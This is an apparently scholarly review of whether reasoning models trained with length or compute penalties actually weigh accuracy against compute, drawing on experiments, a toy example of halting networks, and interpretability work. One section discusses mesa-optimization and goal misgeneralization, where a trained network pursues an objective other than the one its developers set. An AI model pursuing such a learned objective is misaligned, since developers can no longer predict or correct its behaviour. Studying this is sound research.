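Nohara and colleagues trained three models with several length-control methods and many penalty strengths. They found that a moderate penalty often reduced token use and improved accuracy, although saving tokens should normally reduce accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best setting of ALP reached 24.7 percent on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, while training for accuracy alone reached 19.5 percent with more than 12,000.

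No length penalty could have improved accuracy if training without one had already found the most accurate policy, since the unpenalized model could also have written short answers. The comparison does not quite prove that training fell short, because the test questions were new and every model trained for a fixed number of steps. On Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalized setting or slightly better. In the other cases, the penalty seems to have helped training find answers that were more accurate as well as shorter. A developer could not tell from the resulting models alone how much accuracy the penalty had sacrificed to save tokens.

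Nohara and colleagues also found that the answer a model gave most often over many attempts at a question kept getting more accurate as outputs grew longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts had leveled off or declined. With longer reasoning, individual attempts differed from that most common answer more often. The best length therefore depends on whether a developer plans to use one answer or take a vote among many.

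The value of length also varies with difficulty. He et al. drew 64 answers per question from models they had not yet trained. On questions a model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. This is a problem for methods that allow more tokens simply because a question is hard, since the hardest questions may not benefit.

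Their own reward, CARE, therefore penalizes length when the shorter half of a group contains more right answers and rewards length when the longer half does, so the compute price can be negative. Qwen3-4B trained with CARE averaged 57.4 percent on four tests with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8 percent and 7,767 tokens after training for accuracy alone. CARE responds to the benefit of further computation, as an optimal searcher would, but it never weighs that benefit against the compute used.

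### Changes in length that come from the algorithm

Training can change the length of answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, answers on MATH and AIME became shorter with no length penalty (α = 0) and a generous limit of 32,000 tokens. They suggest this happened because the model had not been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. He et al. and Lee et al. also saw shorter answers after training for accuracy alone, but their limits of 6,144 and 8,192 tokens probably contributed, since unfinished answers earn no reward.

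One source of such changes is how GRPO averages over tokens. The original version divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the short answer has a weight of −0.001 and each token of the long one −0.0001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it encourages short right answers more per token than long ones, even though the objective doesn't penalize computation.

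The rebound in Qwen3-4B followed this pattern, and He and colleagues used this form of GRPO. They suggest instead that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations. Some newer algorithms avoid the effect by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

The choice of algorithm can even reverse the effect of a reward on accuracy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO and a cap of 4,096 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 28.9 to 19.2 percent. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the same model with a cap of 4,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 29.8 to 34.4 percent while its average answer shrank from 16,916 to 3,551 tokens. The two projects differed in some other details, such as the reward for wrong answers, but Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute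 their improvement mainly to changes in the algorithm. They normalize advantages over the whole batch of questions instead of each group, allow larger increases in the probability of rare tokens, and discard questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

They also combined this recipe with several more elaborate length penalties, which moved the models along the same trade-off between accuracy and length without improving it. A price should have this effect once training is close to the best available trade-off. The result also suggests that many earlier comparisons between penalties were partly comparisons between poorly optimized models.

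Before they began discarding questions, one of their runs settled at about 2,000 tokens per answer, although any correct answer of up to 4,000 tokens earned the same reward. They attribute this to easy questions dominating the later stages of training. Once they discarded questions, answers shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the limit. Someone who saw only the earlier run might have inferred that the reward penalized every token, but it had no length penalty below the cap.

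## Whether a network inherits the objective that trained it

The third premise is that a network trained on an objective is, in the sense that matters, a maximizer of that objective. This would be unclear even if training always found the best available policy, because "it maximizes" can mean three things. It can be a claim about the network's history, that training selected it for a high score. It can be a claim about its behavior, that it stops at nearly the best possible time on inputs like its training data. Or it can be a claim about how it works inside, that it represents a compute price and compares it with the expected gain from another step.

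Neither selection by training nor weighing gains against the compute price guarantees good performance. Training also produced the parity network that took one step on every input and never solved the task, and a network that weighed its gains but estimated them badly would stop at the wrong times. It is harder to say whether good performance is evidence of weighing.

### Three networks that stop alike

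Suppose a task has short, easy questions and long, hard ones. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and each step adds 0.02. More steps reduce errors as follows.

| Steps | Errors on short questions | Errors on long questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% |
| 2 | 12% | 43% |
| 3 | 5% | 38% |
| 4 | 4% | 33% |
| 8 | about 3% | 13% |
| 9 | about 3% | 8% |
| 10 | about 3% | 7% |

The best policy is to take three steps on short questions and nine on long ones. One more step in either case would lower the loss by 0.01 but add a compute penalty of 0.02. A second extra step would lower the loss by only another 0.004.

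Three networks all stop after three steps on short training questions and nine on long ones, but each uses a different rule. The confidence network stops as soon as its estimated chance of being right reaches 90 percent. The cue network uses only the length of the text. The price network estimates how much the next step would lower the expected loss, and stops when that estimate is less than a stored value of 0.02.

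If they also give the same answers, their training losses are identical, so which one training produces depends on which is easiest to learn from the starting parameters. Training has selected all three for a high score, and they all perform optimally on the training questions, but only the price network weighs accuracy against compute.

If the penalty for a mistake quadruples, the best policy is to take one more step on each kind of question, for totals of four and ten. The confidence and cue networks don't change when they stop. The price network takes the extra steps only if the input states the new stakes and the network scales its estimates to match. The stakes never varied in training, so training did not reward this scaling. A network can therefore contain a compute price and still fail to respond when the stakes change.

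If computation instead becomes four times cheaper, the best policy is again four and ten steps, but none of the networks changes its behavior, because their input doesn't include the price of computation. Retraining the price network at a new price would change its policy, but running it in a cheaper data center would not, because the 0.02 is fixed in its weights.

Retraining would also affect the three networks differently. The price network needs one number changed and the cue network needs two. The confidence network can't reach the new optimum by moving its threshold, because it would need a threshold above 95 percent to take a fourth step on short questions and one of at most 93 percent to stop after ten steps on long ones.

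This limits what one can conclude from experiments that train a separate network at each price, such as Graves's addition task, because a set of cue networks, one for each price, would also take fewer steps at higher prices.

Misleading signs of difficulty distinguish the cue network from the other two. When an easy question has a long, irrelevant introduction, the cue network takes nine steps instead of three. The extra steps add a compute penalty of 0.12 and prevent very few errors. The other two networks stop after three steps if their estimates depend on the question itself. A price network that had learned to estimate gains from the length of the text would make the same mistake, even though it weighed gain against price correctly.

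The remaining two networks behave differently on a question that nobody can answer. The confidence network never reaches 90 percent, so it runs until it hits a limit. The price network predicts no gain from continuing, so it stops after one step.

| New situation | Best policy | Confidence network | Cue network | Price network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost four times as much, and the question says so | 4 and 10 | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 | 4 and 10 if it uses the information |
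| Computation costs a quarter as much | 4 and 10 | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 |
| Easy question in a long text | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 if its estimates are good |
| Short question that nobody can answer | 1 | Runs to the limit | 3 | 1 if its estimates are good |

### Judging the program instead of the process

One can still argue that all three networks are maximizers that differ only in implementation. The best support for this view is a definition of rationality that doesn't depend on how an agent works inside. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) wanted a standard that real machines could meet. No machine can always find the best action in time, and requiring it to optimize its own deliberation leads to the regress problem described earlier.

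They therefore applied the standard to programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l achieves when it runs on machine M in a set of environments E, each with a given probability. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

The utility function describes the designer's problem. Russell and Subramanian write that some agents may represent it explicitly, but that this is "by no means required". All three halting networks can therefore be bounded-optimal for the training questions, whether or not they represent it.

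One of their theorems covers a fixed price c per unit of time. Suppose a machine can run several decision procedures, where procedure i takes time tᵢ and has an expected reward of qᵢ. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest qᵢ − c × tᵢ. For the short questions above, procedures of one, two, three and four steps have net values of 0.68, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.88, so the best program takes three steps and answers. The program doesn't contain the price or compare procedures, because the designer has already compared them.

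The same division of labor appears in their simulation of a mail sorter, which must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. An algorithm uses the distribution of arrival times to choose a sequence of neural networks, with the quicker and less accurate ones first. The sorter runs through the sequence without calculating how long to keep reading, and uses the best result it has when the next letter comes. At about six letters a minute, this worked about 7 percent better than the best single network.

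Weighing can even be a disadvantage. If each estimate of the gain from another step cost 0.005, the price network would spend 0.045 on estimates for every long question and stop exactly where the cue network stops for free. By the standard of the priced objective, the cue network would be the better program. (Adaptive computation time and PonderNet charge per step and not for the work done within a step, so there the estimates would be free. A reasoning model that writes out its thoughts about whether to stop does pay for them in tokens.)

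This also weakens the contrast between satisficing and maximizing. Russell and Subramanian remark that researchers had calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but only by holding the rest of the agent's design fixed. If the design can vary, a network with a confidence threshold may be the best program available, in which case it satisfices while it runs but is also the solution to the designer's optimization problem.

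Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend maximizing models in economics. He compared firms to an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict by assuming he knows the mathematics of moving balls. The player doesn't solve the equations, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots regularly differed from their solutions. Friedman also argued that firms that stray too far from maximum profit tend to go out of business, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated how to maximize it. Training plays the role for networks that competition plays for firms in this argument. As-if reasoning has also had some success with halting networks. The stopping times of Wu and colleagues' models could be predicted fairly well from the compute price in PonderNet's loss.

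Under the as-if view, further training should remove departures from the optimum, and Russell and Subramanian prove a version of this. Suppose a learning algorithm finds, for each running time, a procedure whose reward is within ε of the best, and estimates each procedure's reward to within ε′. With high probability, the program built from these procedures falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε′. More training examples reduce both errors.

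This seems to me the best argument for treating the objective as decisive.

If the cue network wastes steps on easy questions with long introductions, a developer can add such questions to the training data, and the waste should disappear. Corrections like this change the shortcuts inside a network, but the objective stays the same and indicates what behavior the corrections are leading toward.

The theorem, however, assumes a learning algorithm that reliably finds nearly the best procedure, and gradient training doesn't guarantee this. Lee and colleagues' model scored worse on its own priced reward after 1,200 steps of training than after 400. The theorem also measures performance only in the environments E. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who favors bounded optimality as a goal for designing agents, points out that it is not obvious which problems to include in E. If E contains only the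 training questions, a network that is optimal in E may not be optimal on other questions. Nobody has shown that the network is close to optimal when E contains every question that users will ever ask.

### Optimized for a goal, or optimizing for it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that. Good results alone therefore don't show that a system is an optimizer.

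When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, two objectives are involved. Training uses the base objective to choose between networks, and the network uses the mesa-objective to choose between its own outputs. Developers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever worked well enough in training. Once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective.

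This objection does not apply to Russell and Subramanian's definition, which deliberately makes no claim about how a program works. But for the same reason, the definition cannot support the prediction that made the maximizing interpretation interesting, that a network will compute for longer when the stakes rise. That prediction requires some knowledge of how the network works.

Even a network that does pursue an objective may have learned the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. Training can't distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would competently go to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with an agent trained on a video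 game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

Something similar could happen with a compute price. Suppose a reasoning model weighs expected gain against a price on words, although the developer's penalty applies to tokens. In English text with a steady number of tokens per word, the two prices are equivalent. In a language whose words take three times as many tokens, the model's price per token would be only a third of the intended one. Like the price network, the model would still weigh gains against a price, but it would not be maximizing the objective that trained it.

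A defender of the third premise can reply that the developer should train on more languages. That would probably fix this error, but the defender would be conceding that the original training had not made the network a maximizer of the original objective in general.

### How reward changes a network

Alex Turner raises the related objection, discussed in part of *Two notions of a goal*, that reward is not the optimization target. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the network's parameters so that the computations that preceded it become more likely to recur. This process does not require the network to represent the reward or to prefer it to other things. Selecting for high reward also selects for everything that accompanied high reward in training, which for the cue network included a habit of counting words.

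Gwern, a writer on AI, replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The reply is clearly right about algorithms that search for actions with high predicted reward while they run. Adaptive computation time, PonderNet and length penalties have no such search built in. A network trained with one of them could learn to predict its reward and act on the prediction, but researchers would have to show that it had. Such learning is more plausible in reasoning models than in Graves's small networks, because language models are trained on text about rewards and token costs before reinforcement learning begins.

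Whether the objective still influences the network also depends on whether training continues. *Two notions of a goal* observes that learning and acting are separate in an agent with a training cut-off. After deployment the agent only acts, whereas people learn and act at the same time. If developers keep retraining a network on the questions its users ask, training on the priced objective keeps correcting its stopping rule, and the as-if view describes the network and its retraining together fairly well. It describes a network with fixed weights less well, since nothing corrects that network's mistakes.

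### Would training favor weighing?

The three networks have the same training loss, but training might find one of them more easily. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect optimizers. Good performance on a varied task may require a complicated policy, and describing how to search for good actions can be shorter than listing what to do. A bias toward simple solutions would then favor search.

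*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this. A short program that searches may take a very long time to run, whereas a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass. Search uses computation and memory that could support a better policy, and gradient descent doesn't favor short programs strongly enough to make up for this. The post allows exceptions for tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving random mazes. It also defines search narrowly, as evaluating many candidates before returning the best. John Wentworth, who disputes its conclusion, uses "search" to mean general problem-solving, much of which evaluates few candidates directly.

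The price network barely searches in either sense, because it has only two options and comparing a gain with a stored number takes little computation. The post's argument is therefore weak evidence against it. Most of the computation goes into estimating the gain, which is also where training would be most likely to produce shortcuts, such as relying on the length of the text.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, considers whether more capable systems would have to plan more generally. One participant argues that original research involves noticing missing knowledge and finding it in so many different situations that a system able to do it must have learned a general method. The other replies that a system can become more capable by storing better habits. A chess program with excellent learned judgments of positions need not search more than a weak one, and a system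 might plan its chess moves but only repeat jokes it has heard. A reasoning model could likewise weigh compute against expected benefit on math problems but rely on surface cues elsewhere, so we can't infer which method it uses from high capability alone.

### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues' definition may set the wrong boundary for what counts as optimization. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) splits optimization into two kinds of process. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt and has to steer as it goes, with each decision affecting what it can do next. It need not represent what it is steering toward. Demski's examples range from thermostats to plants, and plants achieve complicated things without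 any apparent explicit target.

Training a halting network is selection, because the training algorithm compares many sets of parameters on an objective that includes a penalty for compute. Running the network involves no such comparison and is closer to control, because the network can't undo a step. Talk of maximizing "one level up" uses the same word for both processes.

But Demski's distinction also counts against dismissing a network as a mere product of optimization just because it contains no search. If an experimenter corrupted the confidence network's intermediate results, its confidence would fall and it would take extra steps until it was back at 90 percent. The cue network would still answer after three steps. The confidence network therefore steers toward a target, as a thermostat does, although the target is a level of confidence and not the priced objective. Of the three networks,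 it is the closest to Simon's satisficer.

A defender of the third premise might answer that one can still score a controller on the priced objective. Demski agrees that one can measure a controller against different utility functions, but adds that no single one is the correct choice. He ends undecided, and suggests that selection and control may be kinds of analysis more than kinds of system.

### Everything maximizes something

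Another objection is that the maximizing interpretation is trivial. For any system, one can define a function that equals 1 if the system does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap maximizes the function of behaving like a bottle cap. If "the network is a maximizer" means only that some such function exists, it is true of every system and can't be used to predict what a network will do.

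The three-premise argument avoids this problem because its function is fixed in advance as the developer's task loss plus the compute price. The claim can therefore be false, as it was for the one-step parity network.

Knowing the training objective is not enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs. We can calculate the priced loss for any question with a known answer. On an easy question with a long introduction, the cue network takes nine steps and has an expected loss of about 0.21, compared with 0.11 for stopping after three. Nine steps is therefore a mistake under the objective, but we could not have predicted that mistake from the objective. Many other functions agree with the priced objective on every training question and disagree with it here, including one that adds a large penalty for not matching the number of steps to the length of the text. The cue network maximizes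 that function on both the training questions and this one. To choose between such functions, we need evidence about how the network behaves on new inputs or how it works internally.

### A network that plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning algorithm, and then examined its internals. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The network has 1.29 million parameters and no halting unit, and it does the same amount of computation before every move. But it keeps its internal state between moves, so an idle move gives it more time to compute. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and finishing a level adds 10, so the move penalty works like a compute price.

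Taufeeque and colleagues found that simple formulas applied to the network's internal state could predict which way a box would later leave each square. They then edited the state to indicate each of the three other directions. The box followed the edit 44 percent of the time on average, and in 78 percent of cases it followed at least one of the three. This is strong evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it.

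A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the plan forms. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last steps, which lets an alternative emerge. When paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 channels that store paths, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

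In the 2024 study, the network also solved an additional 4.7 percent of levels when it had to wait six steps before its first move, and the benefit was larger on harder levels. Without this wait, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves. The wait removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When the experimenters replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps on at least 60 percent of levels. Walking in circles therefore seems to serve mainly as extra time to compute.

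The 2025 paper concludes that the network "seeks test-time compute when needed". That reasonably describes its behavior, but it doesn't show that the network weighs the move penalty against the benefit of thinking. One more step is worth the penalty if it raises the chance of finishing by about one percentage point, or somewhat less, since failing also leads to more penalized moves. The experiments don't show whether the circling stops when the benefit falls to about that level, and they used the same penalty throughout.

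There is also little internal evidence of weighing. The 2024 study read the network's prediction of its future reward from its internal state almost perfectly, but found nothing that used such values to decide between plans. It also found no clear representation of whether the network was walking in a circle. On a simple level with two equally good routes, the network took three steps along one, turned around and took the other, wasting moves on a problem that needed no thought.

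Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the circles aren't just a flaw that more training would have removed, because a comparison network without memory almost never made them. But a network without memory would repeat the same circle forever, so training put much more pressure on it to avoid them. The Sokoban network might just wander while its plan is incomplete, which would make its stopping rule more like the confidence network's than the price network's. Levels that it can't solve with any amount of computation would help to distinguish the two, because a network that waits for a complete plan should keep circling on them, while one that compares the gain with the penalty should not.

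## What trained models do when stakes, prices and inputs change

Experiments on trained models can help show whether a model stops at nearly the best time (the behavioral sense of maximizing) and whether it weighs gain against compute price (the internal sense). They can't settle whether it is a maximizer in the historical sense, which depends only on how training selected it. One experiment changes the stakes and measures how long a model computes.

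### Exams with point values

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 olympiad-style math problems. Each problem was worth a stated number of points, and each exam had a single token budget. The prompt stated the budget and asked the model to maximize its total score. The model saw all the problems at once and could take them in any order or skip some. Five of the models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. The other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, were the strongest.

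A shared budget puts an implicit price on tokens, as it did in Yang and colleagues' training. Suppose 4,000 tokens remain for three questions. One is worth 12 points and needs all 4,000 tokens, and the other two are worth 8 points each and need 2,000 tokens each. A maximizer skips the 12-point question and earns 16 points. It ranks questions by points per token, so its effort wouldn't match the point values exactly. But in one version of the exams, each question's points were set at random from 1 to 15, and there a maximizer should clearly favor questions worth more points.

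The models did not. The table gives the average rank correlation between the number of tokens a model used on a question and each of three features of the question. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Questions in the exam | Point value | Position in the list | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.38 | 0.26 |
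| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.11 |

The models used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams, and mostly worked through the questions in the order given (a correlation of 0.68). They used more tokens on harder questions in short exams, but this effect shrank as the exams grew. Fan and colleagues infer that the models keep going once they are in the middle of a hard question, rather than setting tokens aside for it in advance. In exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only about 8 questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on fewer than 5.

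To find out whether these were the right questions, Fan and colleagues also let each model attempt every question alone with up to 40,960 tokens, and used the results to estimate points per token. In ten-question exams with random points and the easy questions first, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59 percent with the best ones, which is what chance would give. They overlapped by 76 percent with the earliest ones. About 32 percent of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the large budget. (Each estimate comes from a single attempt, so the model might have solved some of these on another try.)

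When told to plan how to use their budget, the smaller models worked on 54 percent of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40 percent. But the correlation between their effort on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so they spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the valuable questions. Four of the models also took exams on predicting the output of short computer programs, where they followed the given order almost perfectly and their effort was again unrelated to the points.

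### The same questions at different prices

A more direct test of stakes changes only how many points each question is worth, keeping the questions and their order fixed. When the hardest questions came first, the DeepSeek-V4 models stayed close to the given order even when those questions were worth the least. Flash scored 16 percentage points lower and Pro 19 lower than when the same exam began with the easy, valuable questions.

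Fan and colleagues conclude that models adapted their strategies little when the order of the questions and the points changed, but the results for the smaller models suggest that they adapted somewhat. This table gives the correlation between the order in which a model worked and the order of the list, again with the hardest questions first.

| Model | Hard questions worth more | All questions worth the same | Easy questions worth more |
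|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

In all five models, the correlation was lowest when the easy questions were worth the most. In that condition, Qwen3-32B tended to work from the end of the list toward the beginning, and it scored about as well as when the easy questions came first. The points therefore affected what these models worked on first, at least when the easy questions were worth more. When the points were random, the order of work was almost unrelated to them.

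These results mainly concern the internal sense of maximizing. They are evidence that the models, particularly the two strongest, don't compare the value of a question with the tokens it needs. They don't rule out a fixed internal price, since even the price network described earlier might ignore stakes that never varied in training. They are also weak evidence of how well the models stop on familiar inputs, since an exam with a shared budget is an unusual task. The design may have made the models look somewhat worse than they are. The prompt ended with an instruction to think through each question carefully, which may have encouraged the model to take the questions in turn, and a model writing one continuous text received no running count of the tokens it had used.

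### Effort settings

Some reasoning models accept an effort setting, which is the closest thing to a compute price that a user can give them. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high settings. If a model treats the setting as a price, a lower level should make it drop the reasoning that contributes least to accuracy.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, at all three effort levels on six sets of problems that people had also solved. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens hardly changed between low and high effort. It changed more on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but the differences between tasks were still much larger. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 that were nearly the same at every effort level.

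Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on length, and that training has already fixed how a model divides its tokens between problems. If so, the models resemble a network whose stopping rule is stored in its weights, which bears on the internal sense. The evidence is limited because, as Hu and Wang point out, the setting barely changes the length of the reasoning, so varying it can't show much about what would happen if the length did change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, although the results leaned toward no effect.

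Using the same number of tokens after their price changes can be optimal. If a model already solves an addition problem in about as few tokens as it can, a maximizer has almost none to cut when the price rises, and it gains nothing by adding more when the price falls. Hu and Wang report that an earlier study found negligible effects of effort on accuracy in five of six tasks, which fits the idea that extra tokens at high effort would gain nothing. But the same study also found long reasoning on questions as trivial as 2 + 2, which a maximizer would have cut at the low effort setting.

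Harder problems still almost always took more tokens. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic in four ways, such as adding two numbers or three. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, across both models, all effort levels, and problems written in digits or words. This is weak evidence for the behavioral sense, because a network that stopped when it finished the sum would produce the same pattern.

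A more recent model responds much more strongly to its effort setting. The setting is a number, and raising it steadily lengthens the model's reasoning, according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Accuracy on reasoning and software tasks rises with length, quickly at first and then more slowly. Reinforcement learning covered only a few effort levels, but the model also produced intermediate lengths at settings between them.

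This is good evidence that a halting policy can adapt to something like a new price, at least within the range it was trained on. The evidence is relevant to the behavioral sense but not very relevant to the internal one, because the model may have learned only that a larger number goes with a longer text. If it used the number as a price, lowering the number would shorten its reasoning most on questions where extra tokens help least. Average accuracy and length aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

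### Oracle stopping

Another test for maximizing is whether a model stops when further reasoning no longer helps. Researchers often compare the model with an oracle, an imaginary stopping rule that knows the right answer.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, interrupted Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning after every sentence, made it answer immediately, and chose the best stopping point for each question in hindsight. Stopping there raised accuracy by an average of 8 percent and used 72 percent fewer reasoning tokens on four math tests and one test of using software tools.

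Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did something similar after every line of reasoning, mostly with models that answer questions about images. They call reasoning after the first right answer verbose if the final answer is still right, and harmful if it is wrong. Stopping at the first right answer improved accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. For a text-only Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 91.7 percent. They conclude that models are limited both by how well they reason and by their inability to stop at the right time.

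Losing to an oracle is weak evidence of bad stopping, however, because an oracle also benefits from luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and picks a new answer at random at each of ten checkpoints. An oracle that stops at the first right answer is right 94 percent of the time, while no rule without access to the answer can do better than 25 percent. Real answers fluctuate less than this, but the oracle also has many more chances, since the Qwen3 model wrote an average of 372 lines per AIME question.

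Caldarella and colleagues' tests partly answer the objection that luck explains the result. If it did, harmful overthinking should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where a random answer is often right, as on questions without fixed options. It was about half as common, which makes pure guessing an unlikely explanation. But even without fixed options, an oracle could still exploit the occasional right answer from a model that tends toward a wrong one.

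Rules that a model could follow did much worse than the oracle. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain of thought once its answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row, the average length fell from 17.2 lines to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 63.2 percent. Stopping early saved about 12 lines and lost about 3.3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if saving a line is worth more than about 0.27 points of accuracy. The oracle comparison had suggested that the models could be more accurate with shorter reasoning.

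### Probing for unused information

A fairer comparison uses only information that the network already has. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought into sections that each contained an intermediate answer. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether each answer was right from the network's internal state at the end of its section. The probe's predictions were fairly reliable on questions similar to its training questions. When it gave answers a 90 percent chance of being right, about 90 percent of them were. Probes trained on math problems worked less well on logic puzzles.

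They then used a probe to stop a model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the MATH test problems.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 88.6% | – |
| Probe at least 90% confident | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe at least 85% confident | 88.2% | 24% |

The rule in the second row is better than the model's own at every positive compute price, because it saves tokens without losing accuracy. The 0.4-point difference in the last row is about two of the roughly 500 test problems. Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. This gave about 82.5 percent accuracy, while a probe rule that used a similar number of tokens reached 87.4 percent. The saving therefore came from the information in the probe and not just from shorter reasoning.

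This is stronger evidence than losing to an oracle, because the probe has no access to the right answer when it is used to stop the network. It counts against the behavioral sense for any objective with a positive compute price, and the problems were of a familiar kind. It also bears on the internal sense, because the network's state contains a usable estimate of whether its answer is right, but its stopping rule doesn't make full use of that estimate. However, the probe needed right answers during training, and the rest of the network can't always easily use information that a separate classifier can extract.

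The model's own output probabilities contain similar information. Song and colleagues ended the reasoning when the token that closes it was almost as probable as the most probable alternative (for the Qwen3 models, when the alternative was at most about 1.1 times as probable). Mathematically, this has the same effect as giving the model a small reward for stopping at the end of each sentence, so it works like a compute price added after training. The rule gave these average results on six math and science tests.

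| Model | Accuracy, own stopping | Accuracy, earlier stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |

The first three models could save tokens without losing accuracy, as in the probing study. The oracle had found an 8 percent improvement for the last model. With a rule it could actually follow, that model lost 4 points on these tests, mainly because the rule cut off its reasoning on the AIME problems, but it gained about 2 points on the tool-use tests. The rule therefore failed to achieve most of the oracle's advantage on difficult problems.

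Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, kept several partial chains of thought at once and continued those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 math problems, accuracy rose from 84 percent with ordinary random sampling to 92 percent, and the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. They take this as evidence that models implicitly know when to stop. The result does suggest that the model assigns high probability to short, correct solutions that ordinary sampling tends to miss. But the procedure generates several candidates to find one, so it uses more compute than the length of the final response indicates. Selecting probable text is also different from weighing the gain from continuing against the compute it would use.

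### Answers that change and chains that end

A probe that estimates whether the current answer is right provides only half of what an optimal stopping rule needs. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish two probabilities at each point in a chain of thought. The commitment is the chance of being right if the model answers now, and the verdict is the chance of being right if it continues to the end. The value of continuing is then

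verdict − commitment − λ × expected further computation,

where λ is the compute price. Suppose that two chains both have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer, but that the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right in one and 25 percent in the other. The first should stop and the second should continue, even though they have the same verdict. Conversely, a commitment of 75 percent is a reason to continue if the verdict is 95 percent and computation is cheap.

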